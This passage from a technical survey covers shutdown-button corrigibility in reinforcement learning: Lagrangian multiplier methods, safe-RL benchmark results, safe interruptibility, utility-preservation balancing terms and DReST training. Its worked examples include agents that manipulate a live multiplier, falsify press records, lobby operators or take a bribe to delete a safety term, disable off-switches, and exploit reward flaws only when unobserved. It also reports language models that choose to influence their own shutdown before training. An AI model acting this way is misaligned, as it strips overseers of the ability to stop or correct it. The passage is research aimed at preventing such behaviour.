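Another way to break ties is to reward the policy for being random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. If the designer adds τ times the entropy to the objective, the best policy in the button example gives each action a probability proportional to exp(adjusted reward / τ). Small changes in the multiplier then cause small changes in the policy.

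With τ at 1 and η at 5, the multiplier in variant B falls from 0 to about −9.9 and stays there, and the final policy has a press probability of exactly 0.3. With τ at 0.1, the policy is closer to the original optimum, but it is so sensitive to the multiplier that training settles only if η is below about 1.7.

Language-model training usually uses the KL divergence as its regulariser instead, which penalises a policy for departing from a reference policy. A designer could use the baseline policy as the reference. In the last row below, the reference policy chooses Leave 98% of the time and each other action 1% of the time.

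| Regulariser | Leave | Prevent | Press | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 25% | 7.75 |
| Entropy, weight 1 | 21% | 59% | 20% | 7.59 |
| KL divergence from the reference, weight 1 | 96% | 3% | 1% | 7.03 |

All three policies meet the constraint exactly, but operators would much prefer the last one. Steadying training with entropy produces a reliable version of the cancelling mixture, while steadying it with a KL penalty tends to produce a policy that mostly leaves the button alone. The effect depends on the weight, and at 0.1 the share of Leave falls to 3%.

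Lu and colleagues combine entropy with a rule that slightly shrinks the multiplier at every update:

new λ = (1 − ημ) λ + η × violation

The constant μ sets the amount of shrinkage. The shrinkage steadies the multiplier but leaves a small permanent violation equal to μ times λ. If μ is 0.001 and the multiplier settles near −10, the press probability ends up at 0.29 instead of 0.3. In a test with two actions, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while a version of their method settled with no remaining violation.

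Their proofs also show the effect of making the policy learn faster than the multiplier. One version almost fully retrains the policy before each multiplier update. Another takes a single policy step per update and moves the multiplier slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on computation by about 4 in the first version and 32 in the second, or by about 11 if the second starts from a good policy. For the earlier method of Müller and colleagues, which covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, the factor is 1,024. Separating the speeds isn't enough to prevent oscillation, because the policy in the hand-run example still cycles even though it is fully retrained every time.

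These guarantees require that some policy exists that satisfies every constraint with some margin. They cover small problems whose states and actions fit in a table, and larger ones in which a fixed set of features describes the policy well. Lu and colleagues leave general neural networks to future work.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, smooth the multiplier's response as well. For a fixed policy, the exact multiplier jumps from zero to its cap as the cost passes the budget. They replace this jump with a gradual rule:

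λ = β × (average cost + weighted average cost − budget), kept between 0 and the cap

The weighted average gives more weight to runs with a high adjusted return, and β sets how strongly the multiplier responds. A numerical search finds λ, so the designer doesn't have to choose a step size. The policy and the multiplier provably converge with entropy regularisation, a table of states and a weak enough response, but the tests with neural networks are only empirical.

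This rule can impose a penalty while a policy is still within its budget. That caution is sensible when the constraint limits accidents, but if the constraint sets a minimum probability of a press, too large a penalty would make the agent encourage presses. The proof that training reaches the exact optimum also requires calculating β from the optimal multiplier, which has to be found by training.

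### Optimistic updates for language models

Optimistic methods reduce spiralling by predicting the next step before taking it. Li, Ju and Shroff keep a current policy and multiplier, and update them in two stages:

1. Make a provisional update to the policy using the last predicted multiplier, and to the multiplier using the violation of the last predicted policy.
2. Return to the current pair and make the real update, using the predicted multiplier for the policy and the predicted policy's violation for the multiplier.

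An example with two possible answers illustrates this. One earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, but the model may give the first at most 30% of the time. With a small KL penalty and the same step sizes, ordinary updates failed to converge to the solution, while optimistic updates converged to it.

The distance to the solution provably shrinks by at least a constant factor per round if four conditions hold: the training can choose any distribution over answers, it calculates every average exactly, the reference model gives every possible answer some probability, and some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. For neural networks, the guarantee is only that the last iterate approaches a region around the best policy the network can represent, and the size of that region depends on errors in the updates.

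They also tested the method on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using PPO and a simpler correction that replaces the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. The optimistic version met its safety constraint, while ordinary training ended with worse safety. But they chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable, so the result shows that optimism can rescue a badly tuned run without showing that a well-tuned run needs it. Their code updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive, so a designer who wants to hold the press probability at a target would need separate multipliers for the floor and the ceiling.

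### Keeping the multiplier running after deployment

State augmentation leaves the oscillation in place and uses it by giving the policy the multiplier as an input. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multiplier keeps updating while the agent runs, the long-run average meets every constraint with probability one, and the expected return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin, that measurements are unbiased, and that the trained policy is optimal for every multiplier. A neural network meets the last condition only approximately. Because the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, the agent could still block the button for long periods.

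Yu, Bae and Lee remove the multiplier update. Their agent keeps a running total of past violations and uses it when planning. Its reward falls when the total grows and rises when the total shrinks. The penalty per unit of violation is zero while the agent has a surplus, rises gradually once it has a deficit, and then levels off. Over T steps, both the lost reward and the signed total violation grow roughly in proportion to the square root of T, so their averages per step shrink towards zero. The proof applies to finite sets of states and actions with known rewards and costs.

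For a shutdown button, such an account gives the agent an incentive to accumulate extra presses in routine jobs to offset blocking the button in valuable ones.

### An agent that can see the price

The way an agent is trained determines whether it has an incentive to manipulate a live multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues sample a multiplier during training and hold it fixed while the policy learns to maximise the adjusted reward. Training doesn't reward the policy for changing future multipliers, so it creates no incentive to manipulate them.

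An agent that plans or keeps learning across multiplier updates does have a reason to influence the multiplier. In variant A, the multiplier is −10 and every action scores 7. With η at 5, the agent can block the button three times to raise the bonus for a press from 10 to 13, and then press the button.

| Multiplier | Action | Adjusted return |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Prevent | 7.0 |
| −11 | Prevent | 6.8 |
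| −12 | Prevent | 6.6 |
| −13 | Press | 8.8 |

The average is 7.3, compared with 7 for always choosing Leave, and the multiplier is back at −10, so the agent can start again. Once the agent can predict the multiplier, it is no longer indifferent and prefers to interfere. The gain is proportional to the step size, so at η = 0.5 it is only 0.03 per decision.

Hiding the multiplier would not reliably prevent this, because an agent that remembers recent presses can estimate it. An agent with access to its own software could also change the multiplier directly, or falsify the record of presses used to update it.

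A live multiplier also makes an out-of-date target more harmful, even if the agent has no foresight. Suppose the target in variant B stays at 0.3, η is 5 and the multiplier is at −10 when operators find a serious fault and stop every run for ten updates. Each update adds 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 to the multiplier, so it reaches 25 after the ten updates. The agent then blocks the button for the next 37 updates to bring the average back down.

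## What safe reinforcement learning experiments show

Most experiments with learned multipliers train simulated robots to stay out of danger. The main test beds are Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023). Neither involves human intervention, but the results show how closely training can hold a cost to its budget and how often individual episodes exceed it.

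### Hazards, speed limits and a budget of 25

In the navigation tasks, a robot drives to a goal, pushes a box to it, presses the right one of several buttons, or moves around a circular track. Most of these tasks contain hazard zones that the robot has to avoid. In the velocity tasks, a legged or swimming robot moves forward as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. Rewards measure progress. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) used a version of the goal task in which the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0.01 for each unit of distance it moves closer.

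The cost is typically 1 for each time step in which the robot breaks a safety rule, and the usual budget is 25 per episode. A robot can therefore spend 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode in a hazard zone and still comply. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the budget to zero and found that Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward, because training became unstable. This may be partly because the multiplier can never fall when the budget is zero.

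### Early comparisons

The first benchmark studies compared Lagrangian methods with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) explains that Lagrangian methods adjust a multiplier over many updates, while CPO calculates how to satisfy the constraint within each policy update. The Safety Gym team found that the simpler Lagrangian methods performed competitively.

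Lagrangian methods were less reliable while the agent was still learning. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warned that they often violate constraints during training, because the current multiplier may produce an unsafe policy. In the 2021 goal task, CPO and two Lagrangian methods all made unsafe moves as they learned. The 2021 paper's own method made none, but it used the robot's distance sensors to judge which squares on a 50-by-50 grid of the map were safe, and a designer has no comparable sensor for how an operator will react.

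*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reported the best results in Safety Gym up to that time, using PID control. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. The table gives the *Saute RL* results for a car driving to a goal, measured during training. The last two columns give the cost that 90% and 99% of episodes stayed at or below.

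| Method | Average cost | 90% of episodes | 99% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID control | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID control had a lower average than the ordinary multiplier but worse extremes. Sauté, which is designed to keep every episode within its budget, did far better on both measures and scored about as well on the task. These results come from its different kind of constraint. For a shutdown button, the closest equivalent is a limit on the absolute shift in every run.

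### How much depends on the multiplier

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how sensitive the results are to the multiplier. In the expanded version, they trained PPO agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. From the curves, they read off the multiplier at which the cost should just meet the budget. They then compared agents trained with that fixed value to agents trained with a learned multiplier, updated either by the ordinary rule or by PI control. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

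The best fixed multiplier differed between tasks and between budgets on the same task, even though the researchers rescaled the training signal so that a multiplier of 1 always gave reward and cost equal weight.

The next table shows average costs on the four velocity tasks over the last 5% of training. Each pair of numbers gives the results for the two learned multipliers.

| Robot | Fixed, budget 25 | Learned, budget 25 | Fixed, budget 400 | Learned, budget 400 |
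|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6.3 | 24.5 and 26.6 | 429 | 358 and 347 |
| Walker | 3.0 | 22.6 and 29.8 | 410 | 382 and 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.8 | 22.3 and 16.8 | 284 | 315 and 387 |
| Ant | 0.5 | 27.8 and 18.6 | 506 | 323 and 377 |

The fixed multipliers were meant to make the robots' cost match the budget. With a budget of 25, they made the robots far too cautious. With a budget of 400, results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations from 199 to 428. The Ant robot with a budget of 25 had an average return of about −2,600 with the fixed multiplier and more than 3,300 with either learned multiplier. Spoor and colleagues attribute part of the fixed multipliers' error to the smoothing of the curves. The learned multipliers did better because they adjust in response to the resulting cost.

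This is the best experimental argument for learning the multiplier under the no-shift condition. An agent that incurs a cost of 3 against a budget of 25 is merely cautious if the budget is an ordinary safety limit. But if the constraint were a target press probability of 0.3, the same proportional error would give a probability of about 0.04, and people would have lost most of their ability to stop the agent.

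The learned multipliers are still not very precise. A tolerance of 0.02 around a press probability of 0.3 allows an error of about 7%, and only six of the 16 averages for learned multipliers are that close to their budget. These agents had only a ceiling, so adding a floor might have raised some of the low averages.

In the study's first version, the learned multipliers matched the return of the best fixed one in two of the four navigation tasks and beat it in the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the very different course that training takes when the multiplier changes along the way. In the expanded study, the best method varied with the task and sometimes with the budget, and none of the three methods met a budget of 25 on the goal task. PI control was tested with only one setting, so the study doesn't rule out that careful tuning would help.

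They also recommend testing each task with several budgets. On one task, lowering the permitted cost below about 20 sharply reduced the return, while raising it above 20 added little. Similarly, when a designer sets a tolerance for shifts in the press probability, a result at one tolerance is weak evidence about results at another.

Learning the multiplier avoids having to fix its value in advance, but requires choosing other settings, such as its starting value and learning rate. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that the agent may earn little reward if either setting is too large, and may otherwise violate the constraint. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* set the cap on its multiplier and the step size from a separate sweep of fixed values in each environment. The average multiplier then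 peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap.

### Violations during training and afterwards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested their ADRC multiplier on three robots and four navigation tasks, with four training algorithms, five seeds and a budget of 25. The table shows the share of PPO training episodes that went over budget in four of these tasks.

| Robot and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
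| Car, button | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Car, circle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Racecar, goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racecar, push | 58% | 71% | 47% |

ADRC roughly halved violations compared with the ordinary multiplier in three of the four tasks, but about half of all training episodes still went over budget in three of the four. People supervising the training of an agent with a shutdown button would therefore face violations during much of the training. Two other algorithms, DDPG and TD3, exceeded the budget in about 99% of episodes on the car's button task with every kind of multiplier.

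Some of the paper's tables conflict. The DDPG and TD3 results that one table lists under the car's push task appear in another under its goal task, with several of the ordinary and PID results swapped. ADRC has the lowest average cost in both versions, but the size of its advantage on these two tasks is uncertain.

A finished policy can be better or worse than its training record suggests. On the Hopper velocity task, an earlier Lagrangian method called RCPO had an average cost of 23.2 during training, just within the budget, but its final policies averaged 37.5. This is probably because a robot that hasn't yet learned to run can't break a speed limit, so the early episodes lower the training average. An agent that gets better at influencing people as it learns could show the same pattern, with early runs that look compliant because it hasn't yet learned how to prevent a press.

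The three ADRC versions had final average costs between 9.3 and 10.7 on the same task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say that this safety doesn't impair learning, and one version nearly matched the return of the best competing method on both velocity tasks in this comparison. But adding ADRC to RCPO lowered the final return by 20% on Hopper and 29% on HalfCheetah. These comparisons used three seeds.

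Studies test final policies in different ways. The 2023 study with a budget of zero ran each finished policy for 50 episodes, using the policy's average action instead of sampling. Like greedy decoding, using the average action can violate a constraint that the policy met by choosing at random. Fifty episodes are also too few to estimate a press probability precisely, since a measured rate near 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.065.

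Spoor and colleagues suggest accepting violations during training and deploying the best policy found along the way. This works well if the measurements are accurate. If a designer saves 20 policies that all have a true press probability of 0.22 and tests each for 50 episodes, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will appear to be within 0.02 of the target of 0.3. That policy would have come close to the target only by chance, so the designer should test it again on new episodes before deploying it.

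### Averages, seeds and single episodes

An agent can meet its cost budget on average and still exceed it in many episodes. In tests of final policies on a swimming robot, the two agents trained with PID control averaged costs of 22.4 and 21.3, both within the budget of 25, but 28% and 38% of their episodes exceeded it. With ADRC, the averages were 16.8 and 19.0, and 14% and 12% of episodes exceeded the budget.

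These agents still met their constraint, as the cancelling mixture does. Anyone testing the no-shift condition would therefore have to report how often and in which situations the agent blocks or presses the button, along with the average press probability.

Averages across seeds can also hide failures. With PPO and ADRC, the racecar on the circular track had an average cost of 35.7 ± 39.0 across five seeds. If 39.0 is a standard deviation, at least one of the five must have averaged about 70, nearly three times the budget. Spoor and colleagues found that even with ten seeds, a method that does well on average may produce individual runs that violate the constraint. This matters for a company that trains one large agent, because it gets only one run. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter budget than they need, to leave room for this variation. For a press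 probability, the equivalent is a narrower band around the target, which takes more data to check.

### Multipliers that depend on the state

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested their multiplier network on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps per run. They built it on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and used the same base for the other Lagrangian methods they compared it with. To prevent excessive caution, they relaxed the limit on expected future cost in each state from zero to 0.1.

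Their method had the best combination of return and cost across the eight tasks. The single multiplier and the earlier network from *Feasible Actor-Critic* oscillated strongly, while PID control was steadier but often got lower returns. In the harder button tasks, the rival methods tended either to violate the constraint badly or to be too cautious to do the task well. The results are reported as learning curves and as scores rescaled within each task, so they rank the methods but don't show how often each one would break a given limit.

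The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, they rose around an obstacle, where a fast robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacle, which a fast robot leaves sooner. The earlier network assigned high multipliers nearly everywhere at high speeds. These results support using multipliers to show operators which situations to watch, though a network would have far fewer examples of people pressing a button than of braking distances.

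*EigenSafe* (2025) enforced its constraint without such a network. In theory its multiplier should depend on the state and action, but a single number that grew large enough during training was sufficient. One large penalty is enough when the agent only has to be deterred, but the agent whose jobs are worth 2 and 18 would need a compensating reward of the right size in each kind of job.

### Constrained training of language models

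For language models, the cost usually comes from human judgements. *Safe RLHF* trains a reward model on people's choices of the more helpful of two answers, and a cost model on their choices of the more harmful one. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives the formula that links costs to choices:

P(people judge answer A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(c(B) − c(A)))

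Here c is the cost of an answer. If A's cost is 2 higher than B's, the model predicts that people will pick A as the more harmful answer 88% of the time. Training adjusts the costs to best fit the choices people made.

The formula uses only the difference between the two costs. Adding 5 to both leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine which answers should have a cost of zero. These methods usually set the limit at zero, so the designer needs more information to locate that point, such as labels that mark single answers as safe or unsafe. The probability of a press doesn't have this problem, because each run either contains a press or doesn't, and a model can learn from those records directly.

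Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. This is hard to achieve with a neural network, so Safe RLHF and most later methods limit the average cost over prompts and answers instead. Because safe answers have negative costs, nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9, as in the cancelling mixture.

The primal-dual method learns directly from the comparisons and doesn't need separate reward and cost models, so it trains two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF trains. In tests on one set of safety comparisons and one set of factual questions, it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than most of the methods it was compared with. It outperformed SACPO, which needs the right multiplier in advance, but did only about as well as a SACPO variant that also needs it, so the result supports constrained training more than it supports learning the multiplier.

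These experiments resemble the shutdown problem more than the robot tasks do in one respect, because the cost depends on what people think. But people judge one answer at a time, usually without having interacted with the model before. An agent that works with an operator for hours can influence whether that operator ever wants to stop it, and scoring each answer separately could miss this.

### From hazard zones to shutdown buttons

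Interventions are much rarer than benchmark costs. A robot that uses its whole budget of 25 per episode produces about 500 units of cost in a batch of 20 episodes. The same batch contains about six interventions if the chance of one is 30% per episode, and usually none if it is 1%. Detecting a drop from 30% to 28% takes about 8,100 episodes under the agent's policy and as many under the baseline. A run of 35 million steps, as in the study by Spoor and colleagues, contains 35,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, which is enough for only four such checks of the agent, even if its policy stayed the same throughout.

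A delay between an action and its cost makes the problem worse. A robot that enters a hazard zone incurs the cost at that step, so training can easily connect the two, but an agent might disable a button long before anyone wants to press it. Both Spoor and colleagues and Zhang, Yang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 for costs. A cost two steps ahead therefore keeps 98% of its weight, while a press 500 steps later keeps only 0.7%, so the agent would learn almost nothing about the effect of disabling the button. Removing the discount solves this but makes the cost predictions noisier and harder to learn.

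Existing methods don't work well with much more noise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained the swimming robot with increasing levels of added noise and describe ADRC as robust. But at the lowest level, the final ADRC policy's return fell from 39.6 to 19.7. The share of episodes over budget rose from 12% to 28%, which was still below PID control's 40% without added noise.

Benchmark costs also follow fixed rules. A hazard zone responds to a robot in the same way in every episode, and the robot can't change that response. Human operators get tired, learn from earlier runs and change their minds, so a multiplier that was right last week may be wrong today. An agent can also influence how operators respond, which is the behaviour the constraint is supposed to prevent.

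The largest difference is that the no-shift condition depends on a comparison. Researchers can measure how long a robot spent in a hazard zone from a single episode, but they can't tell from a single run whether the agent has shifted the probability of a press. The benchmarks also have no floor, so researchers count costs far below the budget as a success. The final ADRC policies on Hopper used 37% to 43% of their budget. The same proportions of a press probability of 0.3 would be 0.11 to 0.13, close to the 0.1 that results from always choosing Prevent. The nearest precedent for a floor is the requirement in Roy and colleagues' experiments that an agent look at a marker 90% of the time, but that agent directly controlled where it looked.

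The findings about the algorithm itself should carry over best to human intervention, because they depend little on whether the cost comes from a collision or a person. Learned multipliers keep the cost closer to its target than fixed ones do, but they need retuning for each task and control the average cost better than the cost of a single episode.

Researchers could first test the rest without real operators by adding a scripted supervisor to a standard navigation task. The supervisor would stop the robot with known probabilities, and the robot would be able to block the supervisor's path to the stop button. Because the researchers would know exactly how much the robot changed the chance of a stop, the test would show whether training can keep the probability of a rare, delayed event between a floor and a ceiling. It would also show whether the robot does this by leaving the button alone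 or by alternating between blocking the supervisor and pressing the button itself.

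## Methods that remove the incentive without a learned multiplier

Methods with a learned multiplier enforce the no-shift condition by adjusting the weight on a penalty until the agent's behaviour meets a target. Most other methods aim at the no-incentive condition. They change how the agent learns or what reward it receives, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing an intervention, and they set no target for the probability of intervention.

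### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

An agent is safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent nor to seek overrides, in which a person or a safety system temporarily replaces its actions with others, such as standing still. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property, and that Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, can easily be modified to have it.

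Q-learning and Sarsa both value an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the next action actually taken. Suppose a robot reaches a doorway where carrying on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, and a supervisor makes it stand still half the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values the doorway at 10 and Sarsa values it at 5. If a detour that disables the supervisor's switch carries a penalty of 2, both algorithms value the detour at 8. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to take the detour, and the Q-learning robot doesn't.

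*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions before they take effect. It compared four algorithms, including a "virtual" Sarsa, which is updated as if the agent's own policy will choose the next action, and evolution strategies, which try many policies and favour those that get more reward. It tested them on simplified versions of two gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. One was the corridor in which the agent can disable its off-switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward but then makes many of its moves random.

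| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did the right thing both when a supervisor overrode the agent's actions and when whisky made it stumble, because an agent that ignores overrides also ignores whisky's effect on its movements. A designer can fix this by recording the move the agent intended and treating the stumble as part of the environment. Q-learning would then avoid the whisky. The choice of what to treat as part of the environment also matters for a shutdown button. If a press just ends the run, it is part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to prevent it as it would any other loss of reward.

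In a third test, the agent could do a task in reality for a reward of 2 or in simulation for 0, and exploiting a flaw in the reward added 1 in either place. Before any real task, the supervisor inspected the agent's policy by simulating it. If the agent exploited the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw everywhere and kept getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies produced an agent that exploited the flaw in reality but not in simulation. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that get caught arguably preferable, even though they receive less reward, because they make the flaw obvious.

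If the designer treats a press as an override, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to every action in variant A of the button example. In variant B, where Prevent earns an extra 1 for keeping out dust, it assigns 11 to Prevent and 10 to the others. The compensatory reward produces the same values, but the designer has to calculate the compensation. With overrides, the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, though in variant B it still blocks the button to keep out dust.

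Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning converges to the values it would learn without overrides assumes that the agent keeps carrying out every action in every state. A supervisor who always blocks a dangerous action breaks this condition, so the agent never observes that action's consequences. The proof also covers only values stored in a table. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) adds that safe interruptibility doesn't work with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Many of the constrained experiments use one of these methods, PPO. When Leike and colleagues trained agents in their interruption gridworld, the agent trained with a method based on Q-learning allowed shutdown, while the one trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it.

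### Balancing terms in a simulated factory

An agent that plans with a model of the world can foresee interventions, so its designer has to correct the reward itself. Holtman (2019) tested such a correction in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, using a simulated agent that runs a car factory and predicts its world perfectly. At each step the agent builds ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button later.

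The agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, for each step it lobbies. Delaying the button press by one step gains it 10, because ten petrol cars earn 20 and ten electric cars earn 10. The agent lobbied whenever it had any power to do so. When one round of lobbying delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, the agent kept the button unpressed for all 25 steps of the factory's life.

Holtman first tried to remove this incentive by changing what an electric car earns after the button press. At one level of lobbying power, the agent lobbied for a later press when the new value was 1.5, for an earlier press when it was 2.5, and not at all when it was exactly 2. Someone would have to find that value before starting the agent. If people waited until the press to choose it, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about their choice.

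When people press the button, the balancing term makes the agent calculate a compensatory reward from its own forecasts. As in Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, this is the return the agent expected under the old reward function minus the return it expects under the new one. With 19 steps left and a discount factor of 0.9, the compensatory reward is about 86. Holtman tested this term at five levels of lobbying power. At every level, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, did not lobby, and switched to electric cars after the press.

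Extending the simulation exposed several failures:

- **Side benefits:** When pressing or disabling the button also raised that step's car production by 1%, the agent did one or the other. When production stayed the same, it was indifferent.
- **Useless investment:** The agent stopped production in step 6 to build a faster petrol line, although people pressed the button before it could use the line.
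- **Neglected equipment:** A process was going to destroy the electric-car line at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at a cost of one car. It didn't, so after step 10 the factory built nothing.
- **Bribes:** A visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted its balancing term. It refused four cars and accepted six, then started lobbying.

Holtman fixed the third failure by subtracting 10,000 whenever the agent's prospects under the new reward fell below a threshold. The agent then gave up the car to protect the line. A similar penalty for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to succeed from 6 cars to 5,006. But a very large penalty could make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, because it would make concessions to avoid even a doubtful threat to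 its reward function.

When disabling the button would give the agent side benefits, Holtman recommends making the button hard to disable. The agent could need regular signed messages from people to keep running, so that it would have to steal or crack a key to run without permission. This doesn't address easy ways of influencing the people who send the messages.

Holtman proved that the balanced agent responds correctly to the button under three assumptions: the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact, its rewards don't depend on which reward function it is running, and the rest of the world doesn't respond to that either. The simulated agent also knows exactly what would happen with and without a press. A real agent would have to estimate both, and any error would give it an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed.

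### Rewards that fall with repetition

DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, trains an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. Thornley and colleagues place an agent in a gridworld with coins and a button that delays shutdown. The agent can collect what it can reach in a short run, or press the button first and have a longer one. It plays the same gridworld many times in a series, and each coin earns:

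reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the position of the current run in the series, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, runs can be short or long, and the agent collects everything it can. After one long run, it earns 0.95 for a second long run or 1.05 for a short one. By the 64th long run in a row, the reward has fallen to about 4% of its original value. Over two runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.95, while one that tosses a coin each time averages 2.00. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate and has to choose at random.

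Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this reward over a series of at least two runs is as "neutral" and as "useful" as possible. Neutrality is the entropy of the run lengths. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always picks the same one to 1 if it picks each equally often. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the run length it chose. In the main test, DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for agents trained on coins alone.

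A DReST agent thus presses the delay button in about half of its training runs, which a no-shift constraint based on leaving that button alone would forbid. Thornley and colleagues don't want the agent always to choose the short run either, because it might then give something up to bring about its own shutdown. They expect different behavior in deployment, where the agent can only make shutdown more or less likely. An agent that is willing to choose at random between two run lengths should not give anything up to make one of them more likely.

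The argument depends on further assumptions. One is that the agent dislikes giving up value to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Another is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every possible run length and better for at least one. Thornley and colleagues call the argument plausible but "somewhat speculative".

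In the button example, a neutral agent reliably chooses Leave only if blocking the button lowers its return. Suppose blocking lowers the return by 1 whether or not someone presses the button. If nobody presses it, Prevent returns 9 and Leave returns 10. If someone does, Prevent returns −1 and Leave returns 0. A neutral agent chooses Leave because it is better in both cases. A reward maximiser chooses Prevent because it returns 8 on average, against 7 for Leave. In variant A, blocking doesn't change the return, so the neutral agent picks among all three actions at random. In variant B, it chooses Prevent because the dust cover adds 1 to the return whether or not the button is pressed.

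DReST works somewhat like a multiplier that resets with each series, since both reduce the reward for an overused option. At the right multiplier, the options give equal reward, so training can cycle between them, whereas under DReST an even split between lengths gets strictly more reward than any other policy. But DReST always aims for that even split, while a multiplier can hold a press probability at 0.3 or any other attainable target. DReST also needs an estimate of m to make rewards for different lengths comparable, an adjustment that a multiplier makes by itself.

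A rough estimate of m may be enough. Thornley and colleagues removed m from the formula and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so agents still chose the less common length at least 11% of the time.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with DReST on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. Neutrality was 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. Usefulness was 11% and 18% higher, respectively, than for agents trained on coins alone. The coin-only agents did better on the training gridworlds, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those gridworlds.

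The team has since trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long runs. In 500 test prompts, the models could make an early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower score for each run length. This trade always raised the expected score.

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice |
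|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0% |

Training taught the models only to choose at random between fixed run lengths, so the lower rates are evidence that the training carries over to decisions about the probability of shutdown. However, the trained Qwen model would almost never influence shutdown under greedy decoding but would still do so in about 30% of choices when sampling. The trained Llama model avoided influencing shutdown even when influencing it improved the score for every run length. A neutral agent would have influenced shutdown in those cases, so Llama may have learned an aversion to influencing shutdown instead of neutrality.

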